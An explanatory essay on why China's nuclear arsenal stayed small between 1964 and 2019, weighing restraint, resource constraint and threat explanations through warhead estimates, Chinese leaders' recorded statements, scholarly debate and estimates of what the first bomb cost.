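# China's small nuclear arsenal, 1964 to 2019: chosen restraint or lack of means

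## What did China build between 1964 and 2019, and why does its small size need explaining?

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nor, a test site in the far western region of Xinjiang. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had already tested theirs. China then moved faster than any of them had, firing a nuclear-armed missile in October 1966 and testing a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first test. After that, the arsenal grew very slowly. In 2019 China had about 290 nuclear warheads. The United States had held more than 31,000 at its peak in 1967, and the Soviet Union had more than 38,000 in 1985.

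Scholars disagree about why China's arsenal stayed small. The restraint explanation is that China could have built many more weapons, but its leaders chose not to because they thought a few were enough. The constraint explanation is that China lacked the money, technology, bomb material or institutions for a larger force. The threat explanation is that the size and type of the force followed the leaders' judgement of who the main adversary was and what that adversary could do. The period ends in 2019 because the arsenal has grown quickly since then. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes the US Defense Department's figure for 2024, in the low 600s of warheads.

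### How a few weapons can deter many

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device. A delivery system carries it to the target, and is usually a ballistic missile, launched from land or from a submarine, or an aircraft, which drops the device as a gravity bomb. A country needs both, but not necessarily in equal numbers. One missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, an arrangement known as MIRV. Warheads can also be stored in a depot with no missile assigned to them, which makes it much harder for outsiders to count them.

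Under deterrence by retaliation, a government considering a nuclear attack has to weigh what it would gain against what the victim could do in reply, which strategists call a second strike. If the reply would destroy even a few of the attacker's cities, hardly any gain would justify the attack. Deterrence therefore depends on how many of the victim's weapons would survive the attack, get through any defences and explode. The peacetime total matters only because it affects that number. Strategists use the term counterforce for an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

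A hypothetical example shows how vulnerable a small force can be to attack. Suppose a country has 20 missiles in silos, the attacker knows where all of them are, and one incoming warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying one silo. If the attacker aims one warhead at each silo, two missiles survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, which is still a frightening gamble for the attacker. With two warheads per silo, each missile has only a 1 percent chance of surviving, and the chance that any survive drops to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. The second plan uses 40 warheads, a small share of the arsenal of a country with thousands.

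The calculation treats every shot as independent, and it depends heavily on the attacker knowing where to aim. If the victim has five more missiles that the attacker has never found, all five survive, however many warheads the attacker has. A weak nuclear power can therefore protect its second strike by building more missiles, but also by moving them around, burying them deeper, hiding them or concealing how many it has. China relied a lot on hiding. The political scientists M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, describe how the Second Artillery, the branch of the Chinese armed forces that ran the land-based nuclear missiles, began working in the 1980s to help its missiles survive an attack. It used decoys and kept the location and number of its missiles ambiguous.

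How much is enough depends on what a government wants its weapons to do, and three terms mark out the range:

- *Minimum deterrence* means preventing attack by threatening the lowest sufficient damage with the fewest possible nuclear weapons.
- *Assured retaliation* means keeping a small force of which enough would survive a nuclear attack to do unacceptable damage in return.
- *Limited deterrence* means deterring with a force able to fight a limited nuclear war at several levels of escalation. It takes more weapons, and more kinds of them.

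Most writers have described China's nuclear strategy as minimum deterrence. Fravel and Medeiros prefer the term "assured retaliation" because Chinese leaders cared about being able to strike back after an attack, even though for decades nobody in Beijing defined a "survivable" force or "unacceptable" damage.

### Counting the warheads

China has never published the size of its nuclear stockpile. The American numbers are official and come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), which gives a total for every year since 1962. These totals include weapons in depots that would need work before use, but not retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. The Soviet and Russian numbers in the table below are estimates from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a compilation on the website Atomic Archive. The table has two columns for China. The "later estimate"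 is from the same compilation, and the "older estimate" is one that the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen maintained for years, as reproduced in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. In the last row, the Chinese and Russian figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group whose counts are widely used.

| Year | China, later estimate | China, older estimate | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
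|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 | 5 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1975 | 180 | 185 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 222 | 425 | 23,368 | 38,582 |
| 1995 | 234 | 400 | 10,904 | 18,179 |
| 2005 | 235 | 400 | 8,360 | 7,000 |
| 2015 | 260 | – | 4,571 | 4,500 |
| 2019 | 290 | – | 3,805 | 4,330 |

The two Chinese columns agree until the mid-1970s and then differ by almost a factor of two. Norris and Kristensen used the figure of 400 up to 2005 and cut it to 200 for 2006 because they had new information, not because China had dismantled half its arsenal in a year. Fravel and Medeiros give even lower numbers, with about 75 warheads plus some tens of gravity bombs a decade after the first test, and perhaps 151 warheads in 1985.

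Estimates of the arsenal vary partly because they count different things. Jeffrey Lewis's dissertation, *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2004), put China's operationally deployed warheads at about 80, all for land-based missiles. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons* page listed roughly 145 deployed, including bombs and the missiles of China's one missile submarine, and about 200 with stored warheads added. The older estimate for 2005 was 400. The arsenal was probably hardly changing at the time, though a reader who came across these four numbers separately could easily conclude that its size was swinging wildly.

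Estimates for the end of the period also differ, mostly because they count different sets of warheads. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2019* (Kristensen and Korda, 2019) put the stockpile at about 290. The Pentagon's 2020 report on China's military, with data from late 2019, put it in the "low-200s". The Pentagon's number was for "operational" warheads, while the independent count also included warheads that China had presumably made for missiles and submarines not yet in service, and bombs for aircraft with no active nuclear role. Without those, about 215 remain, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (2020). The Federation cautioned that if the Pentagon meant every warhead China had produced, outsiders have misunderstood how China assigns warheads to its missiles.

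*Chinese nuclear forces* (Kile and Kristensen, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that China had 320 warheads in January 2020. About 240 were for forces in service, including 20 bombs, and about 80 were for new missiles not yet in service. By December 2020 the Federation's total had reached 350, of which 272 were operational, according to Defense News' *Report estimates Chinese nuclear stockpile at 350 warheads* (2020). A gap of 70 or 80 warheads between two careful sources in these years therefore comes mostly from differences in what they count.

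Estimates differ partly because of definitions, but secrecy has also led to some very large errors. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 150–160 warheads in the text of a brief but 360 in a table, and projected as many as 818 by 1994, according to Kristensen's *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Other writers, reasoning from what they took to be China's production capacity, estimated around 2,000 weapons by the mid-1990s. In 2012 rumours of hundreds or even thousands of hidden warheads spread so widely that the general in charge of American nuclear forces publicly denied them.

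The differences between these estimates matter very little for the basic comparison with the American and Soviet arsenals. Even by the higher of the two columns for 1985, the American arsenal was 55 times the size of China's and the Soviet one about 90 times. A Chinese stockpile of 2,000, a figure no serious analyst now defends, would still have been less than a fifth of the American stockpile of 1995. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that China had made about 610 warheads over the whole nuclear age, against more than 66,500 for the United States and some 55,000 for the Soviet Union and Russia.

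The shape of the curve depends heavily on which estimate is used. On the older estimate, the arsenal more than doubled between 1975 and 1985, while China's confrontation with the Soviet Union was at its worst, and then levelled off, which would fit the threat explanation well. On the later estimate, it grew by less than a quarter in the same ten years. Any argument based on a rise or pause in China's numbers in the 1980s may therefore rest on a feature of the estimates rather than of the arsenal.

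### A force that was easy to destroy

The weapons were more vulnerable than the totals suggest. Until the 1980s China relied on a few tens of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the DF-3 and DF-4, which could reach the Soviet Far East and perhaps American bases in Asia. Crews kept most of these liquid-fueled missiles in caves and had to roll them out, stand them upright and fuel them before launch, which would have taken a long time under attack. The DF-5, China's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and its first missile able to strike Moscow or Washington, arrived in the early 1980s. Fravel and Medeiros report that China had only four by the early 1990s and about twenty later in that decade, all in fixed silos, which is roughly the situation in the worked example above. The bombers could reach the Soviet Far East or Japan, but they were parked in the open and seldom on alert.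 The single missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol. China had no early warning of a missile attack, and its radio links might not have survived the first explosions. It also stored the warheads apart from the missiles, so crews would have had to fetch them before China could retaliate.

By 2019 China had only about a quarter more warheads than in 2005, but much of its force had changed. Most of the effort had gone into making the force harder to destroy. China had around 90 ICBMs, many of them solid-fuelled and carried on trucks, and it had put three warheads on some of its DF-5s. It also had four newer missile submarines in service, but Kile and Kristensen found no evidence that any of them had begun deterrence patrols in 2019. They believed that China still kept its warheads in separate storage.

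### What China announced in 1964

China's pledge of no first use and its opposition to arms races both date from its first nuclear test. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, pledges that China will not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". It presents the bomb as a defence against American "nuclear blackmail" and a way to break the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It denounces the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground as a fraud designed to preserve that monopoly. It ends by proposing a world summit on the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and, as a first step, a mutual promise not to use them.

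The statement does not contain the words "arms race". The second policy is clearer in later official language. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2019 China Report* (2019) quotes one example, a promise that China "will never enter into a nuclear arms race with any other country".

A no-first-use policy affects the size of a nuclear force in two opposing ways. A country that keeps to this policy doesn't need weapons for a surprise counterforce attack, or tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield) to stop an invading army. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their thousands of weapons for such purposes. But a country that won't strike first needs a force that can survive a nuclear attack. China kept its force small, but for some thirty years it largely neglected to make that force survivable.

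The pledge is limited evidence of China's motives. A government with twenty ICBMs gives up very little by promising not to start a nuclear war with a government that has thousands of warheads, since starting one would be suicidal anyway. The promise carries some weight because China also accepted disadvantages, above all by storing its warheads separately, which makes a surprise attack slow to prepare and leaves the force more exposed to an attack by another country.

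### Why the small size is a puzzle

*China's Evolving Nuclear Deterrent*, a RAND Corporation study by Heginbotham, Chase and colleagues (2017), calls China an outlier among nuclear states, and there are good reasons to agree. The size of its arsenal alone does not set it apart, since other countries also have small arsenals, and in 1985 China's total was not far from that of Britain (about 350 warheads) or France (about 360).

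One reason China's small arsenal needs explaining is that China lacked the protection Britain and France had. Both were allies of the United States, and by the early 1970s both had put missile submarines to sea, which gave them a second-strike force that was hard to find. The United States was China's enemy from the start, and the Soviet Union became another in the 1960s. Soviet troops massed on China's border, and in the summer of 1969 Moscow openly threatened its nuclear facilities. China had no nuclear-armed ally, yet it did not build a robust deterrent against either superpower.

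The Soviet Union's buildup from a similar starting point is another reason China's small arsenal needs explaining. The Soviet Union too was poorer than its main rival and began years behind. By the older Norris and Kristensen series, it had some 11,600 warheads in 1970, 21 years after its first test. China had 222 or 425, depending on the column, in 1985, 21 years after its own first test. China also conducted only 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, less than 3 percent of the two superpowers' combined total.

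Fravel and Medeiros frame the puzzle as a problem for structural realism, the theory that states put their own security first because no higher authority protects them, and so copy what works for the strongest. The theory doesn't specify how many warheads a state should want, but it suggests that a state facing two far stronger nuclear opponents would care a great deal whether its deterrent was credible. Yet China spent three decades with a deterrent that might not have survived a determined attack, which most Cold War strategists would have considered reckless.

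### What each explanation leads one to expect

The three explanations imply different responses to changing circumstances, and China's circumstances changed a great deal between 1964 and 2019. China went from poor to rich. Its main adversary was the United States, then the Soviet Union, then the United States again. Both adversaries built up enormous nuclear forces and later got rid of most of them.

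| What changes | Restraint explanation | Constraint explanation | Threat explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, technology or bomb material becomes plentiful | Numbers stay roughly level; China spends on making its weapons harder to destroy | Numbers rise, after the years it takes to build | Numbers rise only if leaders also see a danger that calls for more |
| The main adversary changes | Targets and ranges may change; the total hardly moves | No change, unless the switch opens or closes a source of foreign help | Number, range and type of weapon shift to suit the new adversary |
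| Rivals cut their forces | No change, because the level never depended on theirs | No change; China goes on building up to its limit | Growth slows or reverses, if leaders think the cuts have lowered the danger |

The top row separates restraint from constraint. If China kept its arsenal small for years after it had the money, working designs and spare bomb material to build more, the constraint explanation is hard to defend for those years. A jump in the arsenal each time a limit went away would count against the restraint explanation. The other two rows mainly test the threat explanation, since a leader who wants only a few weapons and a leader who can't build more than a few will both ignore an adversary's cuts.

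The table is harder to interpret than it looks because missiles, reactors and submarines take a decade or more to develop. An arsenal in any given year therefore reflects decisions made under earlier conditions, perhaps against an earlier enemy. The limit can also shift from one resource to another. A country may have the money and still be short of plutonium, so the later sections examine the possible limits one at a time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) treats bomb material and warhead testing as what would cap China's future arsenal, and proposes arms control agreements to stop both.

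The restraint explanation also allows for some growth. If "enough" means enough surviving missiles, the number needed rises whenever an adversary gets better at finding missiles or shooting them down. A leader whose beliefs never changed would build more in response to American missile defences, and a leader who simply followed the threat would do the same. This kind of growth therefore can't distinguish between them. It would be much more informative if China built weapons that retaliation doesn't require, such as large numbers of tactical nuclear weapons, or tried to match the superpowers warhead for warhead.

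Few of the scholars rely on a single explanation. Fravel and Medeiros put the leaders' beliefs first, but they also describe institutional constraints. They say the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966–76, left the armed forces without the expertise to work out a nuclear strategy until the mid-1980s, and that secrecy closed the subject to most people who might have tried. Heginbotham and colleagues emphasize threat, treating the United States as the central driver of China's nuclear planning, but they also expect limited resources to hold down the pace and scale of any growth.

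Lewis comes closest to explaining the small arsenal by restraint alone. He argued that China's posture had lasted through so many changes in how its leaders saw the danger that it had to be "the result of choice and not expediency". That steadiness counts against the threat explanation. It is weaker evidence against the constraint explanation, because a country that can't build more will look just as steady as one that doesn't want to. Fravel and Medeiros make a related criticism of Lewis's later book of the same name. They argue that he infers what Chinese leaders believed from the small size of the force, so those beliefs can't then explain the size. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence of what the leaders thought that doesn't come from counting their missiles.

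## How many weapons did Mao, Deng and their successors think were enough?

Chinese leaders never announced how many nuclear weapons they wanted. Their remarks on the subject have come out gradually since the 1980s in collected speeches, memoirs and official chronicles of their careers, nearly all from Party or army publishers. Fravel and Medeiros searched these books, and most of the statements in the table below come from their article. *China's Nuclear Buildup*, by the physicist Hui Zhang (2026), quotes Zhou Enlai's 1957 remark and Mao's remark about West Germany.

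Mao Zedong ruled China until his death in 1976. His premier, Zhou Enlai, headed the committee that ran the weapons program, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen also helped lead the program. Deng Xiaoping was the dominant leader from the late 1970s, followed by Jiang Zemin. General Zhang Aiping was defence minister under Deng from 1982 to 1988. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces.

| Year | Speaker and audience | What he said about numbers | Where the words survive |
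|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Zhou Enlai | The force "should not be large", and China is not racing the nuclear powers | Quoted by Hui Zhang |
| 1958 | Mao, to the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin | Four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany | Quoted by Hui Zhang |
| 1958 | Mao, to the Central Military Commission | China should build "a few", since others say that a country without the bomb doesn't count | Mao's military writings |
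| 1965 | Mao, to the American journalist Edgar Snow | China does not want many bombs, and a few will do | Snow's article; Mao's collected works |
| 1960s | Mao, to the French writer André Malraux | Once he has six atomic bombs, nobody can bomb his cities | Richard Nixon's memoirs |
| 1970 | Zhou, to defence science planners | China doesn't need many, but must have a certain number, quality and variety | Zhou's selected works |
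| 1975 | Deng, to the prime minister of Guyana | China builds a few because others have them | Deng's military writings |
| 1975 | Deng, to missile industry officials | Some deterrent force is useful, but "We are unable to do too much" | Chronicle of Deng's life |
| 1978 | Deng, to Chile's foreign minister | China will stop once it has the power to counterattack | Chronicle of Deng's life |
| 1981 | Deng | "We will have more if they have more" | Chronicle of Deng's life |
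| 1981 | Zhang Aiping, in a speech | The task is "a certain power to strike back", whatever the enemy's numbers | Zhang's military writings |
| 1983 | Deng, to the prime minister of Canada | Even a few weapons restrain the superpowers, who would suffer "some retaliation" | A collection from the Central Military Commission's office |
| 1986 | Nie Rongzhen, in his memoirs | China needed the "minimum means" of hitting back after a nuclear attack | Nie's memoirs |
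| Early 1990s | Jiang Zemin, after the Gulf War | China will keep "a necessary deterrent capability" and spend mainly on conventional forces | Jiang's selected works |

### How far to trust the record

The six-bomb remark is probably the most famous line here, but it is also the weakest evidence. Fravel and Medeiros take it from Nixon's memoirs, in which Nixon recalls what the novelist Malraux told him Mao had said. They date it to 1967, although Malraux's well-known meeting with Mao took place in 1965. Nie's phrase has problems too, because his memoirs appeared 22 years after the first test, and Fravel and Medeiros point out that neither his collected military works nor his official chronicle contains a document in which he used it while in office.

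Mao's interview with Snow survives in two versions. In the Chinese text that Fravel and Medeiros translate, Mao asks what China would do with so many bombs and says that a few is just fine. In Snow's own article in The New Republic, Mao says that a lot of bombs would be useless, since probably no nation dared employ them, and that a few would suffice "for scientific experiments". Snow had taken no notes, so he worked from memory and another participant's written record, and he had agreed not to quote Mao directly. It matters which version a scholar relies on, because wanting a few bombs for experiments is hardly a theory of deterrence.

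Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state, gives broader reasons for suspicion in *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing*. He argues that Chinese officials can say what they like about nuclear policy because no free press, legislature or opposition party will expose false claims. He also thinks Beijing has used its small force and its no-first-use pledge to win diplomatic credit against the United States. An American journalist and visitors from Guyana, Chile and Canada are the kind of people a government would try to win over this way.

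But Mao also told the Central Military Commission in 1958 that China should build a few, and Zhou told the weapons planners in 1970 that it didn't need many. They had little reason to mislead the people who would build or command the force about its size, so these internal statements deserve the most weight. They have their own bias, though, because official editors chose which speeches to print and might have left out any that called for a large arsenal.

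### What the leaders seem to have believed

In 1950, during the Korean War, Mao observed that China had no atomic bombs and could only let the United States strike if it attacked with its own. In *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (1956), an address to the Party's Politburo, he said that China needed the bomb if it didn't want others to bully it.

The idea of having only a few weapons may be older still. The historian Shen Zhihua (沈志華, 2003), in *蘇聯對中國研製核武器的幫助與制約*, a study of Soviet help to the Chinese program, reports that Mao, talking to one of his guards about a trip to the Soviet Union, said the bomb could apparently scare a lot of people and that, since the Americans and the Soviets had it, China could make "a bit" too. Niu Jun (牛军, 2024), in *中国核战略思想起源初探(1945—1955)*, a study of how Chinese nuclear thinking began, finds a good deal of continuity in the leaders' ideas from Hiroshima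 to the January 1955 decision to build the bomb, and finds that these ideas had a lasting influence on strategy.

Fravel and Medeiros infer that China's leaders believed nuclear weapons could deter a nuclear attack, help a country resist nuclear threats and bring prestige, but were no use for winning battles. They thought a country got these benefits once it could do some damage in return, and gained very little by matching its enemies' numbers.

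Zhang Aiping gave the most practical version of this thinking in a 1981 speech. He wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack and be launched more quickly, and he was willing to leave accuracy for later. These priorities fit retaliation well, because missiles aimed at cities don't need much accuracy. A force meant to destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos would need it from the start.

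In a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, the Chinese arms control specialist Sun Xiangli calls this "the theory of a few". Sun argues that the early leaders understood that deterrence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weapons. The earlier example of 20 missiles shows why this could be true. If each has a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack and reaching a city, the chance that at least one arrives is 88 percent. Another 20 raise it to 98.5 percent, and thousands more can add no more than 1.5 percentage points.

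If the missiles are fragile and each has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does so falls to 18 percent. China could raise that back to 88 percent by making each missile ten times as likely to get through, or by building about 190 more of the fragile ones. This is roughly the reasoning behind Deng's 1978 guideline for strategic weapons, "few but capable".

Fravel and Medeiros found no sign that Mao or Deng ever did this kind of calculation. The calculation also assumes that the threat of losing one city is enough to deter an enemy, which neither leader defended. If an enemy would accept losing one city but not ten, China would need many more weapons.

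### Why "assured retaliation"?

Fravel and Medeiros object to calling China's strategy minimum deterrence, the usual label, because the term carries assumptions about size, targets and operations that China never clearly adopted. It usually implies a specific small number of weapons, aimed only at cities. No Chinese leader committed himself to a number, and Chinese military texts did not limit retaliation to cities. *The Science of Military Strategy* (1987), the army's first comprehensive book on strategy, says a nuclear counterstrike should greatly damage enemy troops, weapons and economic power and shock the enemy's spirit.

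In their reading, the demand that some weapons survive and strike back does persist. The choice of label affects what to expect of China, since a government that believes in a fixed minimum should stay at it, while one that wants assured retaliation can add weapons as its enemy's abilities improve.

Fravel and Medeiros argue that a few remarks by Mao and Deng could shape the arsenal for decades because of how the Chinese system worked. The Party controlled the army, and nobody in the army questioned what either leader had said about strategy. Weapons scientists turned the leaders' ideas into plans for warheads and missiles. The Second Artillery looked after the missiles and had little say in how many there should be.

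The leaders also rarely used the vocabulary of deterrence theory. *Weishe*, the Chinese word for deterrence, suggests frightening someone into submission with overwhelming force, which Chinese officials thought of as something the West did. The word doesn't appear in Mao's selected military works and appears only once in the main documents on Deng's thought. Until 1996, China publicly opposed nuclear deterrence.

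The word "assured" in "assured retaliation" is awkward because crews had to roll the missiles out of a cave and fuel them before launch, which left retaliation far from certain. Fravel and Medeiros concede that the documents never explain why a few warheads would do unacceptable damage. They infer from the consistency of the statements that Chinese leaders set the threshold for such damage low. One could just as well infer that the leaders hadn't thought much about the question.

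### Lewis's argument from behaviour

In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, Jeffrey Lewis relies much more on what China did. He argues that restraint was a choice because China's posture stayed the same while the threats changed. That posture included keeping forces off alert and having no tactical nuclear weapons, as well as the number of warheads. According to Lewis, China's leaders, unlike American planners, thought losing control of weapons on alert was a bigger risk than losing weapons to a surprise attack.

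The American defence analyst Brad Roberts reviewed Lewis's later book in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Minimalism*. According to Roberts, Lewis shows that Chinese experts don't equate stability with equal numbers of weapons. They think the situation is stable as long as at least one weapon might get through in retaliation.

Fravel and Medeiros charge that Lewis reasons in a circle, inferring Chinese leaders' beliefs from the small force and then using those beliefs to explain it. Their objection to the method is right, but it seems a bit hard on him, because his book also draws on evidence other than the size of the force. It opens with Nie's statement and includes case studies of China's conduct in disarmament talks and its efforts to restrict military uses of space, though Ford would tell us to distrust diplomats' arguments.

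Fravel and Medeiros also infer from the absence of statements about fighting a nuclear war that the leaders saw no use in it. Their supporting evidence, that China made no serious effort to build battlefield weapons, concerns its forces rather than its leaders' statements.

Roberts considered it uncontroversial that China began with a commitment to minimal forces, but he found mixed evidence that planners in the 2000s still followed it. The Second Artillery had received money and political attention for a decade, and Lewis said little about this.

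### Statements that don't fit so neatly

Deng's 1975 talk to the missile industry is the hardest statement to reconcile with the restraint explanation. He said that China needed some deterrent force and was "unable to do too much". Fravel and Medeiros quote this to show that Deng believed in deterrence. It does show that, but it also suggests that the force was small because China's means were limited, not because a few weapons were enough. The remark is more credible because Deng had no foreigner to impress.

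Mao treated money in a similar way in his 1956 talk to the Politburo. Military and administrative costs were taking 30 percent of the state budget, and he wanted to cut them to about 20 percent and put the difference into factories. He argued that a stronger economy would then pay for more aircraft and perhaps a bomb. He challenged his colleagues to say whether they wanted the bomb completely or only somewhat, because those who really wanted it would accept the cuts. He did not say in this passage that China would stop at a few bombs once it was richer.

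Other remarks cite cost as well as sufficiency. According to Sun, Zhou said in the 1960s that China should not waste money on "excess" weapons because they would add to the country's burden. Teng (2016) writes in *China's Nuclear Deterrence in the Asian and Global Contexts* that three generations of leaders held the same view of nuclear weapons, and that China therefore always took "the most economical path".

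Such statements may express both thrift and strategy. How many weapons a government buys depends on what the next one costs and how much it thinks the next one is worth. Zhou thought extra weapons were expensive and worth very little. Either opinion would have kept the force small, and we can't tell from his words which mattered more.

Some statements also make "enough" depend on the enemy. Deng told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop building weapons once it could counterattack, and in 1981 he said that China would have more if others had more. The two remarks are compatible if the number needed for a counterattack rises with the enemy's ability to prevent one. Taken literally, though, the 1981 remark is a promise to expand as the superpowers did, which fits the threat explanation. Estimates of China's arsenal in the 1980s vary too widely to show whether Deng meant it.

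Mao and Zhou also allowed for growth. Sun reports that Mao warned against having too few weapons to serve their purpose, and that in the late 1960s Zhou wanted reserves of bomb material. Sun treats these reserves as preparation for a bigger force if the danger increased.

### The beggar and the king

Tong Zhao (2026), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects the idea in *The Bomb is Back* that China had a special insight into how few weapons are enough. He knows the restraint case well, having co-edited the volume in which Sun's chapter appeared (Li and Zhao 2016).

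Mao often belittled the bomb, calling it a paper tiger. In January 1955, before China had a serious nuclear program, he told the Finnish ambassador that the United States could not annihilate the Chinese nation with its "small stack of atom bombs". Admirers take such remarks as a sign that Mao understood how hard nuclear weapons are to use, but Zhao answers that Stalin talked the same way after Hiroshima, saying that atomic bombs could intimidate "the weak-nerved" but could not decide a war. Leaders without a bomb had an obvious motive to say this, because they did not want the United States to feel emboldened by its monopoly.

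According to Zhao, Mao also did not act as if he trusted that nobody would use nuclear weapons. In 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union, the political report to the Ninth Party Congress called on the country to prepare for major nuclear wars with both superpowers. Mao led the drafting of a directive for the army to prepare for an early, large-scale nuclear war.

Mao had also talked about nuclear war with alarming calm. According to Time's *Instant Wisdom*, he said in 1957 that if half of mankind died, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. When Snow asked him in 1965 about a similar remark on China's own chances of survival, Mao said he didn't remember making it but might have. Ford sees this side of Mao much as Zhao does, and calls his attitude to nuclear war "almost glibly sanguine".

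Zhao argues that Mao wanted only a small arsenal because he saw that he could not close the gap with the superpowers. They had enormous arsenals, while China's program was new and short of resources. Mao said there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Chinese leaders then accepted what Zhao calls existential deterrence. They could not be sure their small force would survive an attack, and they relied on the enemy being unsure too. Zhao adds that China's attachment to its restrained doctrines weakened as the country grew rich and powerful, as one would expect if poverty had been holding it back.

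### What the restraint side can answer

Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general, uses the image of the king and the beggar in the Carnegie volume for the opposite purpose. Pan thinks that if Mao had raced the United States, the Americans would have dictated China's moves forever. In his view, Mao won sympathy abroad and kept the initiative by refusing to compete and pledging no first use. This account is flattering to Mao and hard to test, because China would have stayed out of the race whether Mao thought restraint was wise or had merely accepted that China could not compete.

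A better reply is that Zhao's gap explains very well why China didn't try to match the United States, but not why it stopped at a couple of hundred weapons when it might have built a thousand. A thousand would still have been far fewer than the United States had, but it would have made a surprise attack on China much more difficult.

A government that saw no point in building more weapons unless it could reach parity must have thought that a larger arsenal that still fell short of parity would add little to its safety. This is close to what the restraint side means by saying that the leaders thought a few weapons were enough. The alternative is that China could not have built or paid for more. That depends on its budgets and factories, and we can learn little about either from Mao's metaphors.

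The comparison with Stalin also proves less than Zhao wants. It shows that "paper tiger" talk is poor evidence of restraint. Stalin belittled the bomb too, and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, so such talk can't explain why China's arsenal stayed small. But Chinese leaders also said that a few bombs were enough, and kept saying so after they had the bomb, whereas Stalin said only that the bomb can't decide a war.

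The events of 1969 are more damaging to the case for restraint. By then China almost certainly had more than six bombs, yet Mao was still afraid that someone would bomb his cities. He had told Snow that probably no nation dared to use nuclear weapons, but he evidently did not rely on that belief. The restraint side can reply that preparing for a nuclear war may only mean preparing to suffer one, and Fravel and Medeiros do find that the army's early work on the subject dealt with civil defence and conventional fighting under nuclear attack, but this does not account for Mao's fear.

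Sun cites the missile engineer Wang Yongzhi, who recalled that in the winter of 1969 Marshal Ye Jianying passed on word that Mao could not sleep without the intercontinental rocket. If this second-hand account is right, Mao wanted a missile with a longer range and did not seem to think he had enough. The account is not evidence that he wanted hundreds more warheads.

The evidence for the restraint explanation is stronger under Deng than under Mao. Zhao says that Deng rejected Mao's view that China had to prepare for nuclear war, and that Deng and like-minded officials gave up battlefield nuclear weapons because they conflicted with a focus on deterrence. Ford, who is skeptical of the restraint explanation, also sees Deng as much more cautious than Mao.

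Even Deng's reasons for caution are somewhat unclear, since he was also moving money from the armed forces to the economy. Zhao reports that Deng instructed in 1985 that "the military should be patient", which suggests he did not think it already had enough.

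## Could China have afforded a larger arsenal?

The size of China's arsenal does not seem to have tracked what the country could afford. Poverty is the most obvious explanation for a small arsenal, and Deng's 1975 remark that China was "unable to do too much" supports it, but if money had been the constraint, the arsenal should have grown as the country got richer. On the later of the two estimates given above, China added about 175 warheads between 1965 and 1975, when it was desperately poor and for most of the time in political chaos, and about 55 over the next thirty years, when it became one of the world's largest economies. On the older estimate, the arsenal grew until the mid-1980s and then stopped growing.

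A country able to build 180 warheads can still be too poor to build a thousand. The early decades were also very different from the later ones.

### What the first bomb cost

Outsiders had to guess what China spent on its first bomb, and in the mid-1960s their guesses ranged from about $250 million to several billion. *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett, 1966) was one of the more careful attempts. Barnett, an army engineer studying at the US Army War College, listed the facilities and staff that a bomb program needs and priced them at American costs. He estimated a total of $2.5 billion from 1957 to the first test in 1964, with running costs of $470 million a year by 1964. His estimate excludes the missiles or aircraft to carry the bomb.

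Barnett also cites the analyst Morton Halperin, who put China's defence budget at more than $2.3 billion. On that budget, the bomb would have taken up to 14 percent of defence spending in an average year and up to a fifth by 1964. The CIA's *Cost of the Program*, from about 1965, gives a guess that military spending was near 10 percent of national output. Output was about $43 billion in 1964, so on that basis the bomb's running costs were about 11 percent of military spending. Both estimates imply that the bomb took a very large share of military spending before China could deliver it.

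The low estimates are hard to believe. France spent about $1 billion on a single uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, according to the CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs*. That is four times the most common estimate for China's entire bomb. But the same CIA paper warns that American prices may be a poor guide to the labour and materials that foreign technicians use, and Barnett based his $2.5 billion estimate on American prices. He also assumed that China had extra enrichment equipment of a kind that nobody had reported seeing on a large scale. His estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

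Barnett's most telling comparison is with fertilizer. India had just paid $65 million for a plant that made 375,000 tons a year. For roughly the price of the bomb, China could have bought 38 such plants, enough to make about 14 million tons a year, compared with its total output of 3.25 million in 1964. China had just been through a famine and needed more grain, though Barnett admits that fertilizer would have helped only with decent weather and a way of getting it to the fields.

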